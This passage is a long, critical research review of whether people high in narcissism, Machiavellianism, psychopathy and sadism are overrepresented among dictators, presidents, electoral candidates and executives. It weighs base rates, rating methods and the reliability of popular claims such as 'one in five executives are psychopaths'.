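# Are People with Dark Tetrad Traits Overrepresented among Those Who Gain Great Power?

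## The claim, the four traits and how common they are

The Dark Tetrad is a group of four personality traits that tend to occur together: narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism. The psychologists Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams grouped the first three as the Dark Triad in 2002, and researchers later added sadism. Much of the research on these traits deals with prisoners and university students. A smaller and much more uneven body of research examines whether people high in these traits are overrepresented among those with great power, such as heads of government, generals and chief executives.

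*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) suggests that people with increased dark traits "might even be overrepresented" among business, military and political leaders. For business, it cites a study of corporate psychopathy by Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010), an article on corporate psychopaths by Boddy, Ladyshewsky and Galvin (2010), and a large community survey of psychopathic traits by Lilienfeld and colleagues (2014). For military and political leaders together, it cites Post (2003) and a study of US presidents by Lilienfeld and colleagues (2012). Although the claim covers four traits, four of these five works are about psychopathy.

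Hitler, Stalin and Mao seemed to them to show these traits in extreme form, and they asked the question because they feared the harm a similar person could do with control of very powerful future technology, including advanced AI. Four years later, in *What is malevolence?* (2024), Althaus and two co-authors put the claim more firmly. They expected people in power to be "substantially more likely than the general population to behave malevolently".

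### The four traits

Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive people for one's own ends, with little regard for morality. Althaus and Baumann note that plenty of people flatter a boss, but very few would kill old friends to make their own position safer. Sadism means taking pleasure in other people's pain. Many people enjoy a harmless mishap that befalls a politician they dislike, Althaus and Baumann write, but hardly anyone would enjoy watching torture.

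Narcissism combines an inflated sense of self-importance with a strong need for admiration and a sense of entitlement. An everyday example is a colleague who steers every meeting back to their own achievements. An extreme example is the cult leader Amy Carlson, who, according to Althaus and his co-authors, usually believed she was the incarnation of a deity called Mother God.

Psychopathy is the messiest of the four traits because the word covers both a cold part (callousness, absence of guilt, easy lying, low fear) and a wild part (impulsiveness, recklessness, law-breaking). The cold part ranges from mild, such as letting a friend down badly and not feeling guilty, to extreme, such as planning a killing for money and feeling nothing afterwards. Psychopathy is also hard to separate from Machiavellianism. In theory the Machiavellian plans ahead and the psychopath doesn't, but the most established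 Machiavellianism questionnaire, the MACH-IV, doesn't measure planning.

To explain why people who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others, the psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed in 2018 that the traits share an underlying tendency. They called it the Dark Factor, or D, and defined it as the tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense while holding beliefs that justify doing so. Psychologists infer general intelligence in the same way, from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others. D is convenient because it is a single number, but it loses information. For example, a person can score very high on sadism and be much less unusual on D.

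All of these traits come in degrees. The evidence is best for psychopathy, where researchers have used statistical methods to test whether psychopaths are a separate group or just the top end of a scale. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) notes that this work and several other lines of research mostly favour a scale. Calling someone a psychopath is therefore a bit like calling them tall, and the number of psychopaths depends on where researchers set the cutoff.

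The usual cutoff for psychopathy comes from the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare developed through research on prisoners. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their files and scores 20 items from 0 to 2. The cutoff is 30 points out of 40, though some researchers use 25 for a milder, "subclinical" level. Several items concern crime directly, including juvenile delinquency and revoked parole.

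This cutoff is a problem for studying leaders. Reaching thirty points takes the equivalent of full scores on fifteen items, so a person who is as cold, grandiose and manipulative as the scale allows, but who controls their impulses and has never been arrested, falls short. Althaus and Baumann think this person is probably more dangerous than someone with all the psychopathic traits. That seems right, because recklessness and a criminal record make it harder to reach high office. Findings about psychopaths in prison, who are the best studied, may therefore not apply to those who might run a ministry.

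### Three questions that get mixed up

People who argue about whether leaders are "darker" than everyone else may be arguing about different things. Leaders could score higher on average, or a larger share of them could be in the extreme tail, where Althaus and Baumann's concern lies. Either could be true because people with these traits are more likely to gain power or because having power strengthens the traits.

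A group's average score on a trait is only loosely connected to its share of extreme scorers, and a modest difference in averages can go with a large excess at the extreme. Suppose a trait follows a bell curve and the average leader scores half a standard deviation above the average adult. Then 6.7% of leaders score more than two standard deviations above the population average, about three times the 2.3% of the population who do. At three standard deviations, the shares are 0.62% and 0.13%, a ratio of more than four and a half.

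This calculation assumes that leaders' scores are as spread out as everyone else's, which may not be true. If voters and company boards tolerate some vanity but reject the worst cases, the average rises while the tail stays thin. If leaders instead have an ordinary average but a spread one quarter wider, 5.5% of them would be above the two-standard-deviation line. Finding out how many leaders have extreme scores therefore requires counting them.

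Even solid evidence that these traits are more common among powerful people wouldn't show why. Ambitious narcissists may rise to power faster or keep it longer, or ordinary people may develop the traits in office (Althaus and Baumann themselves accept that power tends to corrupt). Testing sitting leaders once can't distinguish these explanations, because they all produce the same scores. Researchers would need measurements from before the leaders rose to power. The cause matters because Althaus and Baumann suggest screening candidates for high office, which can only detect people who already have the traits.

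### How common the traits are in the general population

Calling a group overrepresented requires a base rate, which is the share of a comparable general population above the same trait level. Usable figures exist for psychopathy and for narcissistic personality disorder, the clinical form of narcissism, but they are less reliable than they appear.

Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 16 samples totaling 11,497 people, none from prisons or clinics, and estimated the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5%. Rates in individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%. The pooled rate was 1.2% in studies that used the PCL-R or one of its versions, and 5.4% in studies that used other instruments, mostly self-report questionnaires.

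The instruments may not explain that whole gap, because the kind of people tested also varied. The rate was 1.9% in community samples, 8.1% among university students and 12.9% among staff of companies and professional organisations. Most of the student samples had filled in questionnaires, so the effects of instrument and sample are hard to separate. In an analysis that included both, the type of sample still predicted the rate, while the type of instrument narrowly missed statistical significance.

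A worse problem with using these figures as a baseline for leaders is that they already include some leaders. One of the 16 samples consists of the 203 managers and executives whom Babiak, Neumann and Hare studied. Because those managers took the PCL-R, they are included in both the 1.2% and the 4.5%, so comparing managers with either figure means comparing them partly with themselves. Another PCL-R sample, of 224 Canadian men, excluded anyone with borderline or antisocial personality disorder, which presumably lowers the rate.

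The rate also differs by sex. In the six studies that allowed a comparison, it was 7.9% for men and 2.9% for women. On those figures, a group that is four-fifths male should have a rate of 6.9% even if power made no difference, and most groups of top leaders are at least four-fifths male.

*Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022), a later study by some of the same researchers, shows how the measured rate depends on the definition, even within one sample. The team took 682 adults who had completed a standard 240-item personality questionnaire and expressed the main theories of psychopathy in terms of the traits it measures. Under most of their six definitions, a person counted as a clinical case if they scored at least one standard deviation from the average, in the psychopathic direction, on three-quarters of the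 relevant traits. Around 0.55% did, or about four people. Lowering the requirement to 60% of the traits gave a subclinical rate of around 1.65%, three times as high. The team found no significant sex difference and argued that the low rates counter alarmist claims about psychopaths in everyday life. The volunteers were mostly friends and relatives of psychology students, so the true rate could well be higher.

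Estimates of narcissistic personality disorder also depend on the diagnostic rule, and the effect is clearer here because both numbers come from the same survey. Stinson, Dawson and colleagues (2008), in *Prevalence, Correlates, Disability, and Comorbidity of DSM-IV Narcissistic Personality Disorder*, used face-to-face interviews with 34,653 American adults. A diagnosis required at least five of nine criteria, such as a grandiose sense of self-importance or a lack of empathy, and at least one of them had to have caused trouble socially or at work. They found that 6.2% had the disorder at some point in their lives. Trull, Jahng and colleagues, in *Revised NESARC personality disorder diagnoses* (2010), reanalyzed the survey and counted a criterion only if it came with significant distress or impairment. The rate dropped to 1%, as Gawda (2026) notes in *Narcissistic Personality Disorder*, a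 review of studies from many countries. A 2020 meta-analysis by Winsper and colleagues estimated the rate at 1.9%, but it used the stricter 1% figure for the American survey.

Althaus and his co-authors reasonably prefer the looser rule for a question about leaders. The strict count excludes narcissists whose self-regard has brought them promotions and no distress, though these are exactly the people in question. Even the 6.2% figure leaves out people whose narcissism never caused them any trouble. Prevalence also varies with age. Stinson and colleagues found the disorder in 11.5% of men in their twenties, 7.0% of men aged 45 to 64 and 4.3% of men aged 65 and over, so the baseline for a group of leaders should match their ages.

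| What researchers counted | Share of adults | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, all instruments | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% | Sanz-García and colleagues, 2021 |
| Psychopathy, PCL-R and its versions | 1.2% | 0–3.7% | same |
| Psychopathy, community samples only | 1.9% | 0–5% | same |
| Psychopathy, Spanish adults, clinical level | about 0.55% | | Sanz-García and colleagues, 2022 |
| Narcissistic personality disorder, one criterion must cause trouble | 6.2% | | Stinson and colleagues |
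| Narcissistic personality disorder, every counted criterion must | 1.0% | | Trull and colleagues |
| Narcissistic personality disorder, pooled studies | 1.9% | 0.1–5.6% | Winsper and colleagues |

A high score on a narcissism questionnaire is not the same as a diagnosis. In *Validation of self-report measures of narcissism against a diagnostic interview*, a study of 123 people, questionnaire scores shared only 9% to 25% of their variance with the interview result. Leaders who have only filled in a questionnaire therefore can't be compared against the base rates for the disorder.

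Sadism has no comparable prevalence figure because it isn't a recognised clinical disorder, so epidemiologists have no agreed threshold for deciding who counts as a sadist. (Sexual sadism disorder is recognised, but it concerns sexual preferences.) Machiavellianism also lacks such a figure, since researchers treat it as a matter of degree.

The nearest substitute is a dataset of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries who answered the 16-item Dark Factor questionnaire. Althaus and his colleagues went through the answers item by item. Nearly 17% agreed or strongly agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% said they would take a punch if it meant someone they disliked got two. Almost 12% disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable.

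These numbers are startling, but they are not rates of sadism. Agreeing with the line about hell may express a grudge against one person or a liking for strong language, and the questionnaire's makers classify it as a mixture of resentment and self-justification, with no mention of pleasure in pain. Some respondents will have been joking, and others will have hidden their real views. The questionnaire can still show how scores are distributed. On the makers' website, someone who gives the dark answer to every item, but never in its strongest form, scores at the 97th percentile, so about 3% of test-takers score at least that high. Test-takers chose to take part, so they aren't a random sample of any population. Still, researchers can ask politicians the same questions and compare the scores directly, which nobody can do for sadism on its own.

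The choice of base rate can determine whether psychopathy looks overrepresented among leaders. Suppose a researcher tests 200 leaders and finds that eight, or 4%, score above the cutoff for psychopathy. With a base rate of 1%, she would have expected two, so eight is four times the expected number. With a base rate of 4.5%, she would have expected nine, so there is no excess. If she used the PCL-R, the lower figure is the right comparison because it comes from the same instrument. But the interval around that figure extends to 3.7%, at which she would have expected about seven.

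## Leaders judged from a distance: dictators, presidents and candidates

Dictators don't take personality tests, and heads of government almost never do. So researchers judge their traits mostly from biographies, or from questionnaires that historians and political scientists fill in about them.

### Hitler, Stalin and Mao

Narcissism is the easiest of the four traits to document in these three men, and sadism is the hardest. All three put enormous resources into personality cults, which Althaus and Baumann read as a sign of colossal narcissism. But a ruler can also want a cult for practical reasons, because people who must applaud him in public have a harder time working out who else secretly opposes him. A cult is therefore weaker evidence of how a ruler sees himself than it seems.

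For Machiavellianism and psychopathy, the main evidence is how the dictators treated other people. It is beyond dispute that Stalin had old comrades such as Nikolai Bukharin shot. Althaus and Baumann add that he gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch, and that torture under Mao often followed Mao's own instructions. Their sources on Stalin are a book about manic depression in tyrants and an article on tyrants' "malignant narcissism". Both were written by people looking for pathology, who had every reason to collect the most telling stories.

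Ordering torture doesn't prove that a ruler enjoys it, because he may only want to extract confessions or spread fear. The claim that these men took pleasure in it rests largely on two reports. The first concerns the plotters who tried to kill Hitler in 1944. On his instructions, executioners hanged them with piano wire while a camera ran, and Albert Speer, his armaments minister, later said that "Hitler loved the film and had it shown over and over again". Althaus and Baumann take the quotation from John Toland's 1976 biography of Hitler. Speer's word alone is weak evidence. After serving twenty years for war crimes, he built a second career on distancing himself from Hitler, and historians have since shown that he hid much of what he had known and done.

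*Mao: The Unknown Story*, a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, is the source of the second report, that Mao took pleasure in watching torture and imitated what the victims went through. Many China specialists have criticised the book for using its sources selectively and making claims that others can't check. Both stories may be true, but the evidence for them is too weak to establish sadism.

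### Dictators rated by informants

Some psychologists have tried to replace anecdotes with scores. For *Understanding Madmen*, Coolidge, Davis and Segal (2007) asked 19 academics who had published on Hitler to complete a 225-item inventory of mental disorders about him, and five did. Three others wrote back to decline, one because he doubted the study's value and another because he felt he was guessing at too many answers. The team knew of only one earlier posthumous study of this kind, in which Coolidge assessed his grandmother using her three daughters as raters.

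The average person scores 50 on this inventory, and a score of 70 or more may indicate a disorder. Hitler's average scores were 78 for both antisocial and paranoid personality disorder, 77 for narcissistic and 76 for sadistic. The five historians agreed fairly well on his profile across all 38 scales (a typical correlation of 0.72), but less well across the 14 personality disorders (0.55).

Coolidge and colleagues asked the historians to describe Hitler only up to 1933, when he became chancellor, so that his crimes in power wouldn't influence their answers. The researchers concede that this was "most likely an impossible task". Hitler also scored 76 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 69 for schizophrenia, and the team favoured a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia. He may have scored high on so many scales because the historians, who rightly abhor him, attributed most of the unpleasant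 items to him. They didn't do so indiscriminately, though, since they rated him close to average for dependent and histrionic personality disorder.

*Is Kim Jong-il like Saddam Hussein and Adolf Hitler?* (Coolidge and Segal, 2009) extended the method to North Korea's ruler. The journalist Gary Stix reports that Kim's profile closely resembled Hussein's and Hitler's, with sadistic personality disorder ranked first. He also reports that the only informant on Kim was a South Korean psychiatrist, so there was no second opinion to compare with his or hers.

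Even if all these scores are right, they can't show overrepresentation, because researchers picked these men for the harm they did. Suppose there were 500 dictators, and the ten worst mass killers among them all had extreme dark traits. The rate among all 500 could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the other 490 had such traits, to 100%, if they all did. The lower figure is within the range of estimates for psychopathy in the general public. Studying only the ten worst can't narrow this range. The cases are evidence of how common the traits are among mass killers, not among dictators in general.

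Some studies use definitions that largely determine their results. Coolidge and colleagues describe a 1993 proposal by the psychologist John Mayer for a "dangerous leader disorder", whose signs include murdering rivals and committing genocide. Because the criteria include such acts, Mayer was almost certain to find, as he did, that Hitler, Stalin and Saddam met far more of them than Churchill, Eisenhower and George H. W. Bush.

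Althaus and Baumann concede part of this problem in a footnote, where they write that historians and journalists plausibly see more signs of malevolence in leaders who caused great harm and overlook them in leaders who did more good. They also name autocrats who seem to have had kinder personalities: Juan Carlos I of Spain, Atatürk, Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. But they chose these men by outcome too, for their relatively beneficial policies.

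People who dealt with the dictators at the time often saw nothing wrong. Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long, and Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements, though Althaus and Baumann note that politicians sometimes express trust for diplomatic reasons. If the traits were that hard to see up close, much of later experts' confidence may come from knowing what happened next.

Inkblot tests of the men around Hitler found no common pathology. Psychologists tested 21 of the Nuremberg defendants after the war, and a 1995 review cited by Coolidge and colleagues found that their only striking similarity was high intelligence. Inkblots are a crude way to look for callousness or sadism, so the result is weak evidence that these traits were absent. But it does suggest that many people can hold great power in a murderous regime without sharing one personality type.

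### Forty-two American presidents

A fair count needs a rating for every leader, good and bad. *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues, 2012) covers all 42 presidents up to George W. Bush. For the study, 121 biographers, journalists and scholars each completed a 596-item questionnaire about the president or presidents they knew best, describing them as they were in the five years before taking office. This produced 177 ratings, about four per president.

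The experts answered a standard questionnaire about ordinary personality rather than rating psychopathy directly, and the team put their answers into formulas that estimate psychopathic traits. The team then compared the results with the questionnaire's published norms for the general public. Watts, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism*, did the same for narcissism using the same ratings, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

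| Estimated trait | Presidents' average above the public's, in standard deviations | Typical correlation between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Fearless dominance (boldness, charm, calm under threat) | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| PCL-R Factor 1 (callous, grandiose, guiltless) | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| PCL-R Factor 2 (impulsive, antisocial lifestyle) | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Impulsive antisociality | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Grandiose narcissism (showy, dominant) | 0.78 | 0.68 |
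| Vulnerable narcissism (fragile, withdrawn) | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Traits of narcissistic personality disorder | 1.05 | 0.53 |

Lilienfeld and colleagues focused on fearless dominance, but their result for Factor 1 matters more here. The average president has a raised Factor 1 score and an ordinary Factor 2 score, which is a mild version of the cold but controlled profile that Althaus and Baumann consider especially dangerous.

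A gap of 0.74 could make extreme scores much more common among presidents than among the public. If presidents' scores followed a bell curve as wide as the public's, about 10% of presidents would score above a level that only 2.3% of the public exceeds. That would be four of the 42 presidents, compared with one at the public's rate. We can't tell whether there really were four, because the paper lists individual presidents' scores only for fearless dominance.

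The comparison with the public is also less reliable than it looks. The experts used a version of the questionnaire meant for relatives, friends and others who know a person well. The norms come from raters like these, who are probably kinder than biographers, so some of the gap may come from who did the rating. All the presidents were men, and many of them lived a century or more before the people in the norms. The Factor 1 estimate also depends mainly on low agreeableness, so a blunt, competitive, suspicious man can score high on it even if he does feel guilt.

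Raters agreed least on Factor 1. Random disagreement makes any one president's score unreliable, but it mostly cancels out in an average over 42 men. A bias that the raters share would remain in the average, and they had read many of the same books and knew how each man's career turned out. Lilienfeld and colleagues reply that the experts didn't know they were assessing psychopathic traits, and that fearless dominance predicted things with no obvious link to it, such as good relations with Congress. This helps with the worry that experts rated some presidents as bolder because they had succeeded. It doesn't help much with the comparison to the public, because everyone on the list became president, and knowing this may make a man seem more forceful in his earlier life.

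Six presidents also had only one rater each, and George W. Bush's ratings came from two of the papers' own authors, who worked from biographies.

The narcissism result has a different weakness, because a president can score high partly by being outgoing, which isn't a dark trait. The grandiose narcissism score combines parts of extraversion, such as assertiveness, with low modesty and other forms of disagreeableness. Watts and colleagues found that nearly all its links with success disappeared when they controlled for extraversion, and that its links with bad outcomes disappeared when they controlled for agreeableness. The score of 1.05 for narcissistic personality disorder measures how closely presidents resemble experts' description of a typical case, so it can't be compared with the disorder's base rates.

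### Is boldness part of psychopathy?

Fearless dominance comes from the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that Lilienfeld helped create. Critics, including the psychologists Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam, have argued that it isn't central to psychopathy, and a good deal of evidence supports them. People high in fearless dominance tend to be less anxious and depressed than others and to attempt suicide less often. In a sample of 96 prisoners, those who scored higher reported more heroic acts, such as breaking up fights or helping stranded motorists. The trait correlates only weakly with Factor 1 of the PCL-R, and among the presidents it did not correlate significantly with impulsive antisociality.

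Lilienfeld and colleagues answer with studies that link fearless dominance to a weaker startle response under threat, low emotional empathy, manipulativeness and callousness. They leave open whether the trait is necessary but not sufficient for psychopathy, or just a feature that often accompanies it. They are clear that a president who is high only on fearless dominance is not a psychopath. Theodore Roosevelt had the highest fearless dominance score of the 42 presidents but was only slightly above their average on impulsive antisociality.

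If the critics are right, the gap of 0.42 shows only that presidents are bold. Even if they are wrong, boldness alone seems to have done little harm in this group, since it was unrelated to experts' ratings of presidents' unethical behaviour. Scientific American's *Would You Vote for a Psychopath?*, in which a researcher applies the revised version of the same inventory to past leaders and to US presidential candidates, also distinguishes psychopathic traits that help leaders from those that bring disaster.

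### Candidates in 81 elections

Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, cover many more leaders with much less detailed measures. After each of 81 elections between June 2016 and July 2019, scholars of electoral politics rated the main candidates, for a total of 157. More than 1,800 scholars took part, only about a fifth of those invited, and the average candidate had about six raters. The scholars rated each Dark Triad trait using two items, such as whether the candidate tends to be callous or insensitive, on a scale from 0 to 4.

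The two researchers then classified 14 of the candidates as autocrats, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán, Rodrigo Duterte and Donald Trump. All 14 were right-wing leaders who came to power through elections, so the sample leaves out the rulers of countries such as China and North Korea.

The autocrats averaged 3.05 on psychopathy, compared with 2.15 for the other leaders. The gaps were smaller for narcissism (3.39 compared with 2.77) and Machiavellianism (2.83 compared with 2.18). Nai and Toros put the psychopathy gap at 0.67 standard deviations, but they used a formula for groups of equal size. With 14 autocrats and 143 other leaders, the same test result implies a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations.

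Unlike the studies of presidents, this one compares leaders only with each other. Narcissism had the highest average of the eight traits in the survey, and Emmanuel Macron scored above 3.5 along with Putin and Silvio Berlusconi. These scores can't show whether narcissism is overrepresented among leaders, because the scholars didn't rate any ordinary citizens for comparison. The study also included an online survey of 1,199 Americans, but only to check that the traits go together in the same way among citizens as among candidates.

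The comparison between autocrats and other leaders is also partly circular. Nai and Toros stress that they classed the leaders independently of the ratings. But they describe Duterte, for example, as a president who made little secret of using extrajudicial killings, and a scholar rating his callousness would have had the same killings in mind.

The ratings may also be distorted by a halo effect, in which raters who dislike a candidate give him bad marks on everything. A single dimension accounted for 52.6% of the variation across all eight traits, with the dark traits at one end and agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability at the other. This could reflect a halo effect or the Dark Factor, the tendency that dark traits share. The ratings can't separate the two explanations.

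The raters' politics may also have affected the scores, since on average they placed themselves slightly left of centre. Right-wing candidates who weren't classed as autocrats averaged 2.55 on psychopathy, nearly 0.7 points above the average of about 1.9 that the published figures imply for candidates of the left and centre. Autocrats scored a further 0.5 points higher. Right-wing candidates may really be more callous, or left-leaning scholars may see them that way. In earlier work, Nai and his co-authors found that students' ratings and newspaper portrayals mostly matched the experts' scores, but students and journalists could share the experts' bias.

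None of these studies of presidents and candidates estimated sadism, the fourth trait of the tetrad. The closest item was one about bullying in the questionnaire on presidents, which its designers included in a general scale of bad character. The ratings of sadism therefore cover only a few notorious dictators, not leaders in general.

### Six chief executives in fraud cases

Chief executives at the centre of corporate scandals may be less psychopathic than their reputations suggest. Günter Stahl, Milda Zilinskaite and Stephan Döring applied the PCL-R to six chief executives from major fraud cases: Jeffrey Skilling of Enron, Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom, Dennis Kozlowski of Tyco, Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers, Calisto Tanzi of Parmalat and Thomas Middelhoff of Arcandor. Courts convicted all of them except Fuld. Journalists and film-makers often portray such men as psychopaths. According to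 *Psychopaths in the C-Suite*, a summary from Stahl's university, WU Vienna, all six scored above the population average but below the threshold for psychopathy. All six had Machiavellian tendencies, and two had strong narcissistic traits.

Stahl's team picked these six men for the damage they did, just as others picked the dictators. Here that makes the result more telling, because looking at the worst corporate scandals should turn up psychopaths if they are common at the top of companies. However, the PCL-R's items on early misconduct presumably lowered the men's scores, because the team found no sign of dark behaviour in their childhood or adolescence.

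It did find that the six companies had weak internal controls, flawed incentives and strong pressure to conform before these men took over or early in their tenure. According to WU Vienna, the team concluded that a badly run company can encourage a chief executive to act on dark tendencies, and that this behavior then weakens the company's safeguards further.

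## Managers and politicians tested directly

Psychologists have tested very few people at the top of a government or a large company. They have tested more managers, state legislators and candidates for office. These people have far less power than a president, but researchers can question them directly instead of relying on biographies.

### The 203 managers

Much of what people say about psychopaths in business goes back to one study, *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010). It assessed 203 people at seven US companies, which had picked them for management development programmes because they seemed worth investing in. The smallest company had 150 employees and the largest had more than 40,000.

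Paul Babiak was a consultant to the companies. He met all 203 people, spoke to their bosses, colleagues and subordinates, and scored each of them on the PCL-R himself. In some cases he had up to two years of information. He left out two items, on revoked parole and on the variety of a person's crimes, because they didn't apply to managers, and scaled the other 18 up to the usual 40 points. This makes the cutoff a little fairer to people without a criminal record.

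Eight of the 203, or 3.9%, reached the cutoff of 30. Because that number is so small, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 2% to 8%, and it accounts only for chance in who was sampled, not for scoring mistakes.

To compare the managers with the public, the team converted the managers' scores to those of a shorter, 24-point version of the checklist, which other researchers had used on a community sample of 514 Americans. A score of 13 or higher on this version indicates possible psychopathy. About twelve managers (5.9%) scored that high, compared with about six people in the community sample (1.2%). Yet the managers' average score was slightly lower, at 2.17 compared with 2.67.

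The managers were 78% male and the community sample 38%, but this doesn't explain much of the difference in their rates of psychopathy. If men are 2.7 times as likely as women to be psychopaths, as the pooled studies of the general population suggest, a community sample with the same proportion of men as the managers would have had a rate of about 1.7%.

The scoring is a bigger worry. Four-fifths of the managers scored between 0 and 3, and eight of the nine who reached 25 also reached 30. If psychopathy comes in degrees, there should be more people in between. Babiak may have decided early on that a few people were psychopaths and then scored the separate items to match. The item scores were very consistent with each other, which fits this explanation, but there was no second rater to check it. The paper also has a small discrepancy. A score of 18 on the short version is supposed to correspond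 to 30 on the full one, but only 3% of the managers, or six people, reached 18, while eight reached 30.

Colleagues' ratings do suggest that Babiak's scores reflected real differences between the managers. Those with high scores got much worse marks as team players (a correlation of -0.71) and worse performance appraisals (-0.41), but better marks for communication (0.33). The companies collected these ratings separately, but Babiak had interviewed many of the managers' colleagues, so some of the same opinions may have influenced both the ratings and his scores.

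Only 21 of the 203 participants were chief executives, presidents or division presidents, and 45 managed nobody. At a rate of 3.9%, one would expect fewer than one psychopath among those 21, so even if every score is right, the study couldn't have shown whether the people at the very top differ from the rest.

Within the sample, psychopathy was unrelated to rank (a correlation of 0.02). The paper gives the positions of seven of the nine highest scorers: two vice-presidents, two directors, two managers or supervisors, and one person in another management job. High scorers held senior posts no more often than their colleagues, although *Workplace psychopathy* (Fradera, 2013), a digest of a research review, reports that they tended to hold higher positions.

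After a claim spread that one in ten people on Wall Street is a psychopath, Robert Hare, who co-wrote the study, said the figure hadn't come from him or his colleagues. In the same statement, reprinted in Truthdig's *1 in 10 Wall Streeters Is a Psychopath*, he said the 4% in their study couldn't be generalised to managers, executives or chief executives.

### One executive in five

In September 2016, news outlets reported that as many as one in five corporate executives are psychopaths. CBS News' *Where the psychopaths are* attributed this figure to a survey of "261 senior U.S. executives" and said the "CEO rate of psychopathy" was similar to the rate in prisons. The press release behind the story, the Australian Psychological Society's *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says*, describes the 261 as supply chain management professionals. Sanz-García and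 colleagues, who included the study in their meta-analysis, list them as purchasing and supply professionals who belonged to an Australian organisation.

According to the press release, 21% of them had clinically significant levels of psychopathic traits, compared with one in 100 people in the general community and one in five in prisons. Those comparisons don't work, because the study used a self-report questionnaire, the revised Psychopathic Personality Inventory, with a cutoff one and a half standard deviations above the average in the test's norms. If scores follow a bell curve, 6.7% of the public would score above that cutoff. So 21% is about three times the expected share, rather than the 21 times implied by the one-in-100 figure.

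Even a threefold excess may be an overestimate. *Criminal and Noncriminal Psychopathy* (Brooks, Fritzon and colleagues, 2020) reports that 18.3% of a community sample, 11.7% of a business sample and 9.1% of offenders passed the same cutoff on the same questionnaire. The supply-chain professionals' rate, 21%, was barely higher than the community sample's. These three comparison samples were small, so their order may be due to chance. But if ordinary volunteers can pass the cutoff twice as often as convicted offenders, passing it can't mean that someone resembles a psychopath in prison.

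| Group | Number tested | Measure and cutoff | Share above the cutoff | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US managers and professionals | 203 | PCL-R, 30 points | 3.9% | 2–8% |
| Supply-chain professionals | 261 | Self-report, 1.5 standard deviations | 21% | 17–26% |
| Community volunteers | 115 | same | 18.3% | 12–26% |
| Working professionals and business students | 60 | same | 11.7% | 6–22% |
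| Offenders on probation or parole | 44 | same | 9.1% | 4–21% |
| New York finance workers | 55 | Self-report, 2 standard deviations | 7.3% | 3–17% |

The three smaller groups come from Nathan Brooks's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Understanding the Manifestation of Psychopathic Personality Characteristics Across Populations*. Its business sample included MBA students, so it wasn't a group of executives either. The people in this sample did stand out on fearless dominance, but researchers disagree about whether that trait is part of psychopathy. The finance workers come from a 2014 study by Howe and colleagues, which found no link between psychopathy scores and rank in the company.

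Retraction Watch (2018) reports that in June 2017 a journal retracted a review by Brooks and his supervisor, Katarina Fritzon, that contained the one-in-five claim. Fritzon explained that she had paraphrased a passage from another student's thesis, thinking it was from Brooks's, so the retraction was apparently not because of bad data. The study of 261 people seems to be in a separate 2016 book chapter by Fritzon, Bailey and colleagues, in *Problem personalities in the workplace*. Bond University's record of that chapter shows no retraction.

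Croom, who co-wrote the chapter, later gave a different figure. In *12% of corporate leaders are psychopaths* (2021), a Fortune article, he wrote that 12% of senior corporate leaders display a range of psychopathic traits, which he called up to 12 times the general rate. He didn't name the test or the cutoff. If he used the same questionnaire and cutoff as in the chapter, 12% would be less than twice the expected share. A journal article, *Personality Pathology and the Dark Side of Buyer–Supplier Relationships* (Croom, Fritzon and Brooks, 2021), covers two samples of executives. Unlike Babiak and colleagues, it reports a significant relationship between psychopathy and seniority.

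### Other occupations and the armed forces

The pooled rate of 12.9% for staff of companies and professional organisations adds little independent support because it is largely based on these same numbers. Apart from a mixed group of university students and staff, only three of the samples that Sanz-García and colleagues collected came from workplaces. Two were Babiak's 203 managers and the 261 supply-chain professionals. The third was 204 workers at an Australian advertising agency, about a tenth of them senior. The pooled rate therefore combines 3.9% on one test with 21% on a very different one, and few of the people it covers can have been top leaders.

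Some larger surveys compare the average scores of different occupations. The psychologist Kevin Dutton had 5,400 people fill in a psychopathy questionnaire online and state their jobs. In Britain, the ten highest-scoring occupations included chief executives, priests and chefs. The respondents chose to take part and nobody checked their job titles, so I don't put much weight on the ranking.

The meta-analysis has no prevalence figure for senior military officers because none of its studies sampled officers. The nearest evidence is a 2014 community survey of 3,388 people by Lilienfeld and colleagues, which Althaus and Baumann cite. People in dangerous jobs scored higher on psychopathic traits than people in safe ones, and managers scored higher than non-managers. But the survey doesn't show which soldiers become generals, and its dangerous jobs included policing, firefighting and mining as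 well as military service. The questionnaire was also a short form of the one that measures fearless dominance, so a soldier or a miner could score higher just by being unafraid of danger.

### Candidates for German state parliaments

Politicians rarely answer questions about their own dark traits, but many did in a German survey. Maier, Dian and Oschatz (2022), in *Who Are the “Dark” Politicians?*, contacted all 3,842 candidates in six state elections in 2021 and 2022, and 43.5% took part. After removing people who had rushed through the online form, they had 1,632 usable responses.

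The candidates rated their agreement with six statements on a scale from 1 to 5. One was "I want my rivals to fail", and another was that it is wise to keep track of information to use against people later. The statements cover Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and spitefulness, but not sadism. The 1,441 candidates who answered these questions averaged 2.50. Maier and colleagues note that this is about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than in a sample of German students.

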